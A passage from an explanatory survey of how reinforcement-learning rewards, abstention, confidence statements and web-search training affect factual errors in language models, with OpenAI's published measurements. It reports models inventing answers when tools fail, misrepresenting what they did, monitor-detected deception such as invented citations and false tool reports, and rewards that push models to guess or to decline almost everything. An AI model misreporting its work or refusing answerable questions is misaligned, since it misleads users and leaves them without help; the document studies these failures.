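| Support, checklist and relevance | 22% | 33% | 33 | 29% |
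| Checklist only | 10% | 39% | 47 | 38% |

Rewarding only support nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but halved the creative-writing wins. Rewarding only the checklist had the opposite effect. Rewarding a weighted sum of support (0.5), the checklist (0.4) and relevance (0.1) improved on the original model on every measure. This was the most balanced result, but it lost most of the gain in accuracy.

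Rewarding support alone harmed the DeepSeek model more. On LongFact, its share of fully supported answers rose from 22% to 44%, but its checklist coverage fell from 22% to 13%. In early runs, its answers had become much shorter within a few training steps, so the researchers added a fixed penalty for answers too short to grade. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a checklist prepared in advance but penalizes excessive length, which suggests that a model trained with a checklist is more likely to write too much than too little.

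These findings seem to conflict with those of Chen, Asai and colleagues, who also used an all-or-nothing reward and saw little damage to other skills. One difference is how the rewards treat claims that the grader can't settle. In *From Refuse to Richness*, an answer with a single unsupported sentence loses its whole support score, so leaving out an obscure but true fact is the safe choice. Chen, Asai and colleagues penalized only contradictions, which gave their models less incentive to leave such facts out.

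### Training a model to state its confidence

A developer can teach a model to attach a probability to every answer instead of teaching it to decline. Wei, Yang and colleagues compare the reward formulas of three such methods. Let *c* be the stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

- RLCR: *y* − (*c* − *y*)²
- SaySelf: 1 − 2(*c* − *y*)²
- Rewarding Doubt: log *c* if the answer is right, log(1 − *c*) if it is wrong

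All three reward the model for stating its confidence honestly. Under RLCR, a wrong answer scores −0.81 if the model states 90% confidence and −0.04 if it states 20%. If the answer has probability *q* of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states a confidence of exactly *q*.

The formulas differ in how much they reward correct answers. When the model's confidence is honest, the average RLCR reward is *q*², so the model still gains by finding better answers. Under SaySelf's formula, a wrong answer with zero confidence scores 1, the same as a right answer with full confidence. Rewarding Doubt gives both answers its maximum score of 0. If either of these last two formulas were the only reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with zero confidence, so the developer needs some other way to keep answers accurate.

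Wei, Yang and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model of this kind gives false answers to questions beyond its knowledge, because it always answers. That is true, but an answer labeled 10% likely is hardly presented as fact. Stated confidence also lets a developer choose a different threshold for accepting answers in each product after training, whereas a three-way reward fixes the threshold during training.

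### New knowledge, better recall or more restraint

Reinforcement learning of this kind is a poor way to teach new facts, since it can only reinforce answers the model already produces. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses eight dates at random, the chance that one is right is about 2%. Reinforcing a lucky guess doesn't help with anyone else's birthday. But training could still help the model use facts it already has, or recognize questions it should decline.

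The clearest way to tell whether training changed what a model knows or only when it chooses to answer is to make it answer every question. Chen, Asai and colleagues did this with PopQA, a set of short factual questions. When Qwen3 8B was free to decline, training cut its wrong answers from 71% to 27%, and the trained model declined 55% of the questions. When it had to answer everything, its accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% afterwards. Training had barely changed the model's knowledge but had made it better at choosing when to answer, and the accuracy of the answers it chose to give rose from 22% to 40%.

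Accuracy can also rise because a model guesses more. In the *TruthRL* experiment, the right-or-wrong reward led Llama to answer the 15% of questions it had previously declined, and the share of questions it answered correctly rose by 4.6 percentage points. The extra answers would explain the whole gain if about 31% of them were right. Before training, 38% of Llama's attempts had been right, so guessing alone could account for the gain. Qwen2.5 would have needed to get 39% of its extra answers right, compared with 27% of its earlier attempts, which suggests that its answers to other questions improved too.

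Wang and colleagues' 2025 study also found signs of better recall, but only on familiar kinds of questions. Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA, whose training questions they had used, rose from 34% to 45%. On the much harder SimpleQA questions, it fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. Part of the gain on TriviaQA may reflect better formatting, because answers had to match the stored ones exactly. MiMo first learned to hold back wrong answers, whose rate on TriviaQA fell sharply in the first 40 training steps. Its accuracy rose substantially only after that.

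For long answers, researchers can count correct claims. The Meta model's supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0 per answer, so it wasn't merely saying less. It may have recalled more by reasoning first, or it may have chosen easier facts. A checklist of specific facts can distinguish these explanations, which a count cannot. *From Refuse to Richness* reports that trained versions of Qwen wrote fully supported biographies from memory less than 1% of the time, whichever reward they had trained on. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' missing knowledge about the people, which the training could not supply.

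Hu and colleagues found that a model often knows the facts it gets wrong while reasoning, so these errors leave more room for better recall. They compare each reasoning step with the model's other attempts at the same question, and give more credit to steps that agree with those attempts. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) instead uses a grader to check each reasoning sentence against evidence, and adds the average result to the reward for a right answer. On HaluEval, a hallucination test, a Qwen3 base model scored 51.1 after ordinary reinforcement learning, 52.4 with the reward for agreement and 54.3 with the check against evidence. These gains are small, and rewarding agreement can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

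When Wang and colleagues had a grader verify every claim in the model's reasoning, performance on LongFact got worse. They suspect that the grader counted tentative ideas as false claims even when the model went on to correct them.

Models that learn to say "I don't know" in training may not do so in ordinary use either. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in only half of the training prompts. When they tested the model on such questions without the instruction, it declined none of them. They advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a product sends to the model with every conversation.

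## Training trials for answers from web search

A model with web access can look up what it doesn't know, but it also has more ways to go wrong. Suppose someone asks when Etelka Morvay, the invented botanist, left the botanical garden in Vienna. The model has to make five decisions, and a mistake in any of them can produce a false or unsupported answer:

1. Whether to search. The model may have a year in memory, and that year may be wrong.
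2. What to search for. A query about the garden's history may miss her, while "Etelka Morvay obituary" finds the right page.
3. Which page to trust. A genealogy site might give 1936 and the obituary 1938.
4. How to report what it read. If the obituary states that she left her post in 1938, the model shouldn't write that she left Vienna.
5. What to write if it finds nothing. It can admit this or guess.

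### From quoting pages to learning by trial and error

OpenAI and DeepMind each trained an early model to back up its answers with evidence. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), a version of GPT-3, used a text-only browser to open web pages, collect passages from them and cite those passages in its answers. It learned first from recordings of people browsing and then from people's comparisons of answers. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) supported its answers with word-for-word quotes from web pages, and could decline a question when a scoring model rated its best answer too low.

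Newer search agents, models that search repeatedly before they answer, mostly learn through reinforcement learning:

1. The model reads the question, writes some reasoning and writes a search query.
2. Software runs the query and adds the best few passages to the model's text.
3. The model reads them, then either searches again or gives its final answer. Developers limit the number of rounds.
4. A program or a grader compares the final answer with a stored one and gives it 1 point or 0.
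5. The model makes several attempts at each question. Training then makes the better attempts more likely, usually with GRPO, the method that compares each attempt with its group's average.

Search-R1, a method from 2025, follows this pattern. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, object that such a reward gives a model no incentive to report that a search failed. When the searches find nothing, even a poor guess scores better on average than abstaining, as it does on tests that give no credit for abstentions. Rewarding a lucky guess also reinforces every step before it, including the useless searches. In their experiments, a model that could search but earned nothing for abstaining declined only 1.2% of questions and answered 43.6% wrongly.

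### Rewarding a model for admitting that a search failed

Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba and City University of Hong Kong tried to fix this with a reward for abstaining. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 5,000 questions that require facts from more than one document, such as who directed a certain actor's first film. The model could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and take up to 20 turns. A larger open model, GPT-oss-120b, judged its answers.

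The simplest approach is a fixed reward, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and something in between for abstaining. This failed when the model had no earlier training in search. With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the model declined 99.9% of the test questions and got none right. In theory, that reward makes a model abstain only when its answer has less than a 5% chance of being right.

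Zhang and colleagues blame how much easier it is to abstain than to do a search with several steps. The arithmetic of the training method probably made this worse. Suppose that 15 of 16 attempts at a question are wrong and the other is an abstention. The training program subtracts the average score and divides by the spread, so the abstention gets the same large boost whether it earned 0.05 points or a full point. A model that can't yet search well will produce many groups of attempts like this early in training.

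Their remedy, AWA-RL, makes the reward depend on the question:

reward for abstaining = 1 − *p*^*γ* − adjustment

Here *p* is how often an earlier version of the model, trained without abstention, got the question right, with anything below 5% counted as 5%. The exponent *γ*, called the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1. When *γ* is 1, abstaining earns 0.5 points on a question the earlier version got right half the time, and 0.95 on one it almost never got right. When *γ* is 0.2, these rewards fall to 0.13 and 0.45, so the model gains from answering even when it is fairly unsure.

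The adjustment prevents the collapse into constant abstention. After each batch of questions, the training program compares how often the model abstained with how often it should have, according to the formula. The program lowers the reward for abstaining, to as low as −1, if the model abstained too often, and raises it if the model abstained too rarely.

The table shows results for models that first learned to search by imitating 5,000 successful examples from GPT-oss-120b. Each result is an average over three test sets. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the other published rates.

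| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 56% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 65% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 75% |
| AWA-RL, *γ* = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66% |
| AWA-RL, *γ* = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 74% |

With *γ* at 0.2, the model gave 15.7 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than with no reward for abstaining, and only 2.3 fewer right ones. It must have declined many of the questions it would have answered wrongly, because declining at random would have left the accuracy of its attempts at 56%. With a fixed reward of 0.2 instead, the model gave about as many wrong answers but 4.1 fewer right ones per 100 questions.

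The advantage of adjusting the reward over keeping it fixed mostly disappears if wrong answers lose points. Zhang and colleagues prefer a *γ* of 0.2 because it has the best RA-F1, the harmonic mean of the first and last columns. But if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, that model scores 0.25 per question, while AWA-RL with a *γ* of 1 and the fixed reward of 0.6 both score about 0.30. A developer who wants a cautious model that already knows how to search could therefore use the simpler fixed reward. The adjustment seems essential for a model that must learn to search and abstain at the same time. Such a model got 45.9% right and 29.5% wrong with the adjustment and a *γ* of 0.2, compared with 49.3% and 49.0% without a reward for abstaining.

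Mixing unanswerable questions into the training data worked badly. When they made up 30% of the questions, the model that had first been trained to imitate examples declined only 1.8% of the test questions, while the model without that training declined 52% and got 30.5% right. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* found that making 10% of the training problems unanswerable was enough to restore abstention in mathematics, but it measured abstention on problems that nobody could solve. The questions in these search tests have stored answers, and a model can learn to recognize an impossible question without learning to notice that its own search has failed.

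Zhang and colleagues warn that training may also make a model especially likely to decline questions about minority cultures and other topics that its training text covers poorly. Models tend to know less about these topics, and abstaining earns more reward on questions the model used to get wrong.

### Searching only when needed and using what was found

A reward for the final answer also gives equal credit to correct answers reached in very different ways. The model may have found the answer on a page, or known it and skipped the search. It may also have searched several times, ignored the results and answered from memory.

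Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, a study from Tencent and several universities, reward these cases differently. Their reward uses two estimates between 0 and 1. The first, *b*, is how likely the model is to answer correctly without searching. The second, *d*, is how likely it is that the answer depended on the retrieved passages. The scores are:

- 1 + 0.5*b* for a correct answer without a search
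- 1 + 0.6 × *d* × (1 − *b*) for a correct answer after a search, minus 0.02 if the model searched more than once
- 0.05 for a wrong answer
- −0.1 for a reply in the wrong format

The table shows the reward for a correct answer in some invented cases with at most one search. In these cases, *d* is 0.9 when the model used the passages and 0.1 when it ignored them.

| | No search | Searched and used the passages | Searched and ignored them |
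|---|---|---|---|
| Model rarely knows the answer (*b* = 0.1) | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Model usually knows the answer (*b* = 0.8) | 1.40 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

The researchers test whether the model can answer without search by turning search off and asking the question again. To test whether an answer depended on the passages, they delete the passages just before the final answer and have the model finish. If the answer changes, it depended on them. The model's written reasoning stays in place and might already contain the answer, but deleting the reasoning too led to the same conclusion about whether the answer depended on the passages in about 95% of cases.

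Running both tests on every attempt could more than double the number of answers the model must generate, so Cheng, Ma and colleagues run them on only 300 separate questions and train two small classifiers to predict the results from the model's internal numbers. They retrain the classifiers about every 25 updates because the model keeps changing. Without retraining, the classifier that predicts *b* did no better than chance after 150 updates.

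They compared the method with ten other training methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, again with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. One comparison model, here called the GPT-5 judge, was trained with a reward that included GPT-5's rating of how well the retrieved evidence supported the answer. The first two columns of the table give the smaller model's results on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. For the last two columns, three people read 180 correct answers from each method and judged whether the retrieved passages supported each answer. The remaining answers had partial support.

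| Training | Right | Searches per question | Correct answers fully supported | Correct answers unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but told to search | 25.0% | 2.2 | 40% | 21% |
| Adapted Search-R1 | 35.2% | 3.3 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5 judge | 40.2% | 3.2 | 68% | 8% |
| Search-G1 | 45.3% | 2.1 | 73% | 5% |

Rewarding the use of evidence clearly made answers better supported. When the researchers removed the part of the reward that depends on *d*, people found 18% of the correct answers unsupported, up from 5%. Both figures cover only correct answers, so this difference means that readers can check more of the answers, not that fewer are false.

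The other gains are less certain. Search-G1 beat the adapted Search-R1 by 10.1 percentage points, but the most accurate competitor by only 1.6 (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.4). For the models trained on Natural Questions, the lead over Search-R1 shrank to less than one point on three other question sets. On 600 questions that both models answered, 36.0% of Search-G1's answers were both right and supported, compared with 35.5% for the model trained with a GPT-5 judge. Search-G1's main advantage over that method is that it needs fewer searches and no outside judge during training.

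Search-G1 also did not learn to skip the search when it could answer without one, though it did learn to stop after one search. On a sample of 1,000 HotpotQA questions, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 1.06 searches on questions it could answer without searching and 1.05 on all questions. It searched more than once on only 4% of the questions it could answer without searching, compared with 49% for Search-R1.

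### Support is not the same as truth

Several other methods reward faithful use of sources. Proof-of-Use (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) checks whether citations are valid, whether changing the evidence changes the answer, and whether the answer agrees with the evidence. CTRL-RAG (2026) compares how probable an answer is with and without the supporting documents.

AWA-RL also has a reward for citations. GPT-oss-120b checks whether the documents the model cites contain all the facts needed for the answer, and deducts points for irrelevant documents, since the model could otherwise cite everything it found. Citation coverage has a weight of 3, compared with 2 for the final answer. The model can earn credit for finding half of the evidence even if its answer is wrong, which helps it learn from failed attempts.

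All these rewards teach a model to rely on the pages it finds, so its answers can be wrong when the pages are wrong. Cheng, Ma and colleagues tested this reliance by replacing the right answer in the retrieved passages with a wrong one. The 3-billion-parameter Search-G1 model kept its original, correct answer in only 3.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% for Search-R1 and 6.9% for the model without search training. The researchers count a low figure as a success because it shows that the answer depended on the evidence, but the same dependence would be a failure for a user whose search returned a false page.

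The two trials therefore leave the third of the five decisions, which page to trust, almost untested. Wikipedia has errors, but a fixed copy contains few of the advertisements, copied pages and deliberate falsehoods that a model finds on the open web. A reward that compares the final answer with a stored one gives some protection, since relying on a false page usually leads to a wrong answer and a low score. But the model can only learn to avoid bad pages if its training searches return some.

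Search-G1 also has no separate score for abstaining. "I don't know" earns the same 0.05 points as a false answer, so this reward favors guessing too. A model can learn to use evidence well when it finds some but still guess when it finds none. Adding AWA-RL's reward for abstaining might fix this, although the two rewards could interfere with each other.

### When the search tool fails

A search that runs but finds nothing gives the model some information about the web, or at least about its own queries. If the search never ran, the model gains no information, and an answer that appears to rest on a search misleads the user even if it is true.

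OpenAI rewarded GPT-5's main reasoning model for admitting failure on impossible tasks. It had found that its earlier models made up information when a tool such as the web browser was unreliable, so it included questions where the tools were disabled or returned error codes.

The table compares gpt-5-thinking with o3, the older reasoning model. The first two rows give the share of replies that misrepresented the model's reasoning or what it had done, so lower is better. The last row gives the share of unanswerable or badly posed questions on which the model abstained, so higher is better.

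| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

The large improvements were on the kinds of failure that OpenAI had simulated in training, including missing images and broken tools. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a public test of questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. This suggests that a model can learn to report an obvious obstacle without getting much better at recognizing questions it can't answer. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two models differ in many other ways and the tests differ in difficulty.

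A year later, OpenAI used a simpler test for GPT-6 Astra. The model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable, and the grader checks whether the final message mentions this. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. On a slightly updated version of the test later that month, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Sol. For the smaller Luna models, the older version failed nearly three times as often as the newer one.

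These ratios don't show how common the failure was, since a tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI ran the test without the instructions it adds in its products to discourage this behavior, so the rates in ChatGPT are probably lower. The test checks only whether a response discloses that the model couldn't search, so a response with that disclosure passes even if it then states a falsehood from memory, and a true answer without it fails.

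Progress has also been uneven. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

### What search training does to answers from memory

Many products run a model without a search tool, so a model trained to search will often have to answer from memory. Search training could make it worse at this by teaching it to give confident answers that only a search could justify, or to stop recalling facts that it can easily look up. It could also make the model better, if practice at noticing missing evidence helps it notice what it doesn't know.

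Neither trial settles this. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy and abstention only with the search tool on. Cheng, Ma and colleagues turned search off, but they used the results to sort questions and train their classifiers, not to compare how well each model answered from memory before and after training.

Their sorting does show that access to search can make a model miss questions that it would answer correctly without it. For each 3-billion-parameter model, they took the HotpotQA questions that it had answered correctly without search and asked them again with search on. The model without search training got 38% of them right, the one trained with Search-R1 got 54%, and the one trained with Search-G1 got 57%. Each model had its own set of questions, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

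Part of the loss may come from correct answers that were worded differently from the stored ones. With search on, an answer had to match the stored one exactly, apart from details such as capital letters and punctuation, while some of the study's tests without search accepted any reply that contained the stored answer. For the untrained 3-billion-parameter model, about a fifth of the HotpotQA answers that passed the looser rule failed the stricter one. This is too few to explain a loss of more than 40%, so the models probably also replaced correct answers from memory with information they had misread or only partly found.

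After 150 updates, the original classifier for *b* could no longer predict which questions the model could answer without search, but a retrained one still could. Search training had therefore changed what the model could answer from memory, how its internal numbers represented this, or both. The test can't tell which of these happened, or whether the model knew more or less than before.

In the *FLAME* experiment, a model trained to prefer biographies written with retrieved documents became much less accurate when writing biographies from memory. That model had to reproduce the facts without seeing the documents. A search agent has the retrieved passages in its context when it answers, so training mostly teaches it to read them. Search-G1 also excludes the passages from the training update. Training is therefore likely to harm a search agent's accuracy less, but it could still do so if the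 agent learns to guess after a failed search.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to answer both with and without web access and tested it in both settings. The results show that one model can improve in both, but not whether training for one setting helped or harmed the other, because OpenAI did not publish results for a version trained for only one. A direct experiment would train copies of one model with and without search, then test every copy in both settings, with and without the option to abstain.

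## Developers' measurements with browsing on and off

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to make fewer false statements both with web access and from memory, but disclosed almost nothing about how. Its system card describes training rewards related to flattery and impossible tasks, but none for factual accuracy. People outside the company can therefore see from the published results how much the models improved, but can't trace the improvement to a particular method.

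### Ordinary questions with browsing on

The first test used questions typical of those people ask ChatGPT, with browsing on. The table covers two reasoning models (gpt-5-thinking and its predecessor o3) and two faster ones (gpt-5-main and its predecessor GPT-4o). The first three columns come from OpenAI. The last is calculated from them, assuming that every claim not counted as wrong was correct.

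| | Claims wrong | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |

These figures agree with the improvements stated in the system card. For the reasoning models, the claim-level error rate fell by 65% and the share of answers with a major error by 78%. For the faster models, the drops were 26% and 44%.

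On average, gpt-5-thinking gave 0.5 fewer correct claims and about 0.8 fewer false claims per answer than o3, a tradeoff most readers would accept. The tradeoff was worse for gpt-5-main, which lost more than two correct claims for each false claim it avoided.

Major errors became rarer even relative to the number of false claims. For about every five false claims, o3 gave one answer with a major error, while gpt-5-thinking gave one for every seven. The newer model's errors were therefore either less serious or more concentrated in a few answers.

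A grader with web access produced these results, and people agreed with it on 75% of the claims they checked.

### The same questions with and without the web

OpenAI ran its second group of tests with browsing on and off, using questions from the two LongFact sets (broad concepts and particular objects) and from FActScore (biographies). The table shows the share of claims that the o3 grader judged wrong, taken from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

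| | gpt-5-thinking, browsing on | o3, browsing on | gpt-5-thinking, browsing off | o3, browsing off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 0.7% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| LongFact-Objects | 0.8% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| FActScore | 1.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 24.2% |

OpenAI summarized this as more than five times fewer errors in both settings. That holds for all six comparisons, where o3's rate is 5.4 to 6.5 times as high.

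Web access helped most with biographies, where it removed about three quarters of each model's errors. On broad concepts it removed only a quarter of o3's errors and about a third of gpt-5-thinking's. This fits the theory about arbitrary facts, since a person's dates and jobs may appear only once or twice in the training text, while thousands of pages explain a broad concept. But the small reasoning model o4-mini made more errors about concepts with browsing on, in 3.1% of its claims compared with 2.3% with browsing off.

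On all three tests, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without web access than o3 made with it. The choice of model mattered more on these tests than web access did.

The lowest rates also limit how often the grader can have raised false alarms, since these count toward the measured rate. On one test, gpt-5-thinking's rate was 0.7%, so the grader's false-alarm rate on those answers was probably no higher than 0.7%. The results don't limit how many false claims the grader missed.

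With browsing on, gpt-5-thinking had an error rate of 4.5% on ordinary ChatGPT questions but at most 1.0% on these tests. Part of the gap may come from the graders, since OpenAI used one for the ChatGPT questions and another for the tests. Real users' questions may also be more specific than LongFact's, which leaves a model less freedom to choose facts it can state correctly.

### Why the choice of comparison matters

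GPT-5's progress in answering from memory looks larger when it is compared with o3 than with GPT-4o. This table shows results with browsing off. The long-answer rates come from OpenAI's chart, and the SimpleQA results come from its system card.

| Browsing off | LongFact-Concepts, claims wrong | LongFact-Objects, claims wrong | FActScore, claims wrong | SimpleQA, right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
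| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% | 44 / 52 / 4% |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% | 46 / 47 / 7% |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% | 54 / 46 / 0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 55 / 40 / 5% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 11 / 31 / 58% |

On LongFact, gpt-5-thinking was no more accurate than GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason before it answers, but it did better on biographies. The faster GPT-5 model, gpt-5-main, did slightly worse on biographies than GPT-4o, which it replaced. GPT-5's gains on long answers from memory therefore came mostly from correcting a weakness in OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. That weakness was even worse in o4-mini, which got 37.7% of its biographical claims wrong.

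GPT-4o may have scored well by making fewer or safer claims. The number of correct claims per answer would help settle this, but OpenAI published it only for the ChatGPT questions. On those questions, with browsing on, GPT-4o's error rate was as high as o3's.

### How a model can be wrong 4% of the time and 40% of the time

Without browsing, gpt-5-thinking got 1.1% to 3.7% of its claims wrong in long answers, but it answered 40% of SimpleQA questions wrongly. Both results can be correct because the tests give the model different amounts of choice about what to say.

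If a user asks what year Etelka Morvay was born, an honest model must either give the right year or admit that it doesn't know. If the user asks who Morvay was, the model can write about mosses and Budapest and leave out the year. A long answer also contains many easy claims, such as that she was a botanist, and each counts as much as a difficult one.

gpt-5-thinking got 42% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted wrong. Its much lower error rate on biography claims is consistent with this if a few of those claims are as hard as SimpleQA questions. For example, if 7% of the claims are that hard and the model gets 1% of the others wrong, its error rate across all claims would be 0.07 × 42% + 0.93 × 1% = 3.9%, close to the measured 3.7%.

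The smallest model, gpt-5-thinking-nano, answered only 11% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, but just 0.9% of its claims about broad concepts were wrong. Evidently, a model can know few obscure facts and still have a low error rate on LongFact-Concepts.

On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of questions correctly, compared with 54% for o3, so its knowledge of these facts barely improved. But its error rate in biographies fell by a factor of 6.5, probably because it became better at selecting what to include. That would match the trial in which Qwen3 8B learned when to answer without learning new facts. Caution on short questions increased less, since gpt-5-thinking declined only 5% of them.

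The 40% figure is more relevant to a developer whose product looks up single obscure facts without a search tool. The long-answer rates are a better guide for someone who wants a general introduction to a subject.

### GPT-5.2, by subject

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) covers GPT-5.2. OpenAI again used questions typical of ChatGPT and a grader with web access, and described GPT-5.2 Thinking, the reasoning version, as equal to or slightly better than its predecessors.

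OpenAI also had a language model sort the questions by subject. With browsing on, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in each of five areas:

- business and marketing research
- finance and tax
- law and regulation
- academic essays
- news and current events

These are claim-level rates. Even at 1%, an answer with 20 claims could have about an 18% chance of containing an error.

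The website Aigazine gives overall figures for three generations, without stating whether browsing was on.

| | Claims wrong | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

If these figures are right, GPT-5.1 was less accurate than its predecessor. They also can't be combined with the August figures into one series. In August, GPT-5 Thinking got 4.5% of claims wrong and made a major error in 4.8% of answers. Four months later, the share of wrong claims was a quarter as high, but the share of answers with a major error was 1.5 times as high.

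Updates to the model can't easily explain why the two rates moved in opposite directions, so the test probably changed. In August, the model made about 7.5 claims per answer. At that number, an error rate of 1.1% means about 0.08 false claims per answer, so nearly every false claim would have to be a major error in a separate answer. The later grader more likely found many more claims in each answer, which would lower the claim-level rate even if the answers stayed the same.

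OpenAI also looked for deception in real use, using a monitor to check the reasoning behind GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers in a large sample of pre-release traffic. It found deception 1.6% of the time, much less than for GPT-5.1 and slightly less than for GPT-5. Deception here includes invented facts and citations, false reports about tools, and answers more confident than the reasoning behind them. A wrong date given in good faith would not count, so this figure isn't a hallucination rate.

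When a question referred to a missing image, GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than earlier models to invent an answer. OpenAI found that this was partly because some prompts required a fixed format, such as a single whole number, and the model followed that instruction instead of abstaining. Programs that use a model through the API often require fixed formats too, so developers should allow "unknown" as a value.

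### Percentage cuts on difficult questions

In 2026, OpenAI began testing its models on questions chosen because models tend to get them wrong. It announced most results as percentage reductions, which are listed in the table. Instant models were ChatGPT's fast default models. High-stakes prompts are about medicine, law and finance.

| New model | Compared with | Errors on high-stakes prompts | Errors on user-flagged conversations |
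|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, browsing on (March) | Prior models | −26.8% | −22.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, browsing off (March) | Prior models | −19.7% | −9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | −52.5% | −37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | More than −60% | About −30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | About −60% | About −60% |

Only OpenAI's March announcement, *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026), reports results separately for browsing on and off. In both tests, the model improved more with browsing on than with it off, which suggests that it became better at using search results. OpenAI illustrates this with a question about the biggest baseball signing of the 2025–26 offseason. GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, from the previous offseason. GPT-5.3 Instant correctly named Kyle Tucker's contract with the Los Angeles Dodgers.

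The announcement gives only the percentage cuts in errors, so it doesn't show in which setting errors fell more per 100 claims. For example, if the older model got 5% of its claims wrong with browsing on and 20% with browsing off, a 22.5% cut would remove about 1.1 errors per 100 claims with browsing on, while a 9.6% cut would remove about 1.9 with browsing off.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) gives no separate figures for browsing on and off, but it reports that the model became better at deciding when to search the web. If the model searched more often during the tests, some of the 52.5% improvement came from searching, and a developer who runs it without a search tool would see a smaller improvement.

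The accompanying report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), describes a third set of prompts, representative of ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts. OpenAI warns that none of the three sets shows how often errors occur in ordinary use. It chose difficult material to get a more sensitive measure. If only 1% of a model's claims are wrong, 1,000 claims contain about ten errors, too few to detect a modest improvement reliably.

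### Two reports on GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on user-flagged conversations. In August, OpenAI reported in *GPT-5.6* (2026) that a new version of Sol reduced errors by roughly 60% on each of three sets of difficult prompts, including the user-flagged set.

Both statements can be true. The August version was a different model with the same name, and OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast model it was replacing in ChatGPT. The July comparison was with the reasoning model GPT-5.5. The reports may also have used different conversations.

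GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer errors than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, and the August version of Sol made about 60% fewer than GPT-5.5 Instant. Together this would be a reduction of about 81% in five months, but the two results can be combined only if the prompts, the grader and the use of browsing stayed the same, and OpenAI doesn't report that they did.

Error reductions in smaller models can also vary by subject. GPT-5.6 Luna reduced errors about as much as Sol on high-stakes prompts, but only half as much on the other two prompt sets. Quoting only the high-stakes result would make the two models look equally accurate.

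### What user-flagged conversations measure

The July report on GPT-5.6 and the September card for GPT-6 Astra both used only conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI now measures whether the new answer in these conversations contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user reported.

These conversations have an advantage over LongFact and FActScore because they contain mistakes that people encountered and cared enough to report. But users can report only what they notice. Someone who asks about Etelka Morvay because they know nothing about her is unlikely to question a birth year of 1893. Users also sometimes flag true statements that they think are false.

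Selecting conversations in this way can favor the new model. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 10% of questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made only of questions the old model got wrong, the old model would be wrong nearly every time, if it tends to repeat its mistakes, and the new model would be wrong about 10% of the time. The old model would appear to make almost ten times as many mistakes as the new one, although the two are equally accurate.

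The real bias must be smaller, because successive models share many weaknesses. Its size also depends on which models made the mistakes that users flagged. OpenAI took the conversations from users of its "prior models" but did not name those models. The test favors the new model if the conversations came mostly from the older model it is compared with, but there is much less reason to expect a bias if they came from models older than both.

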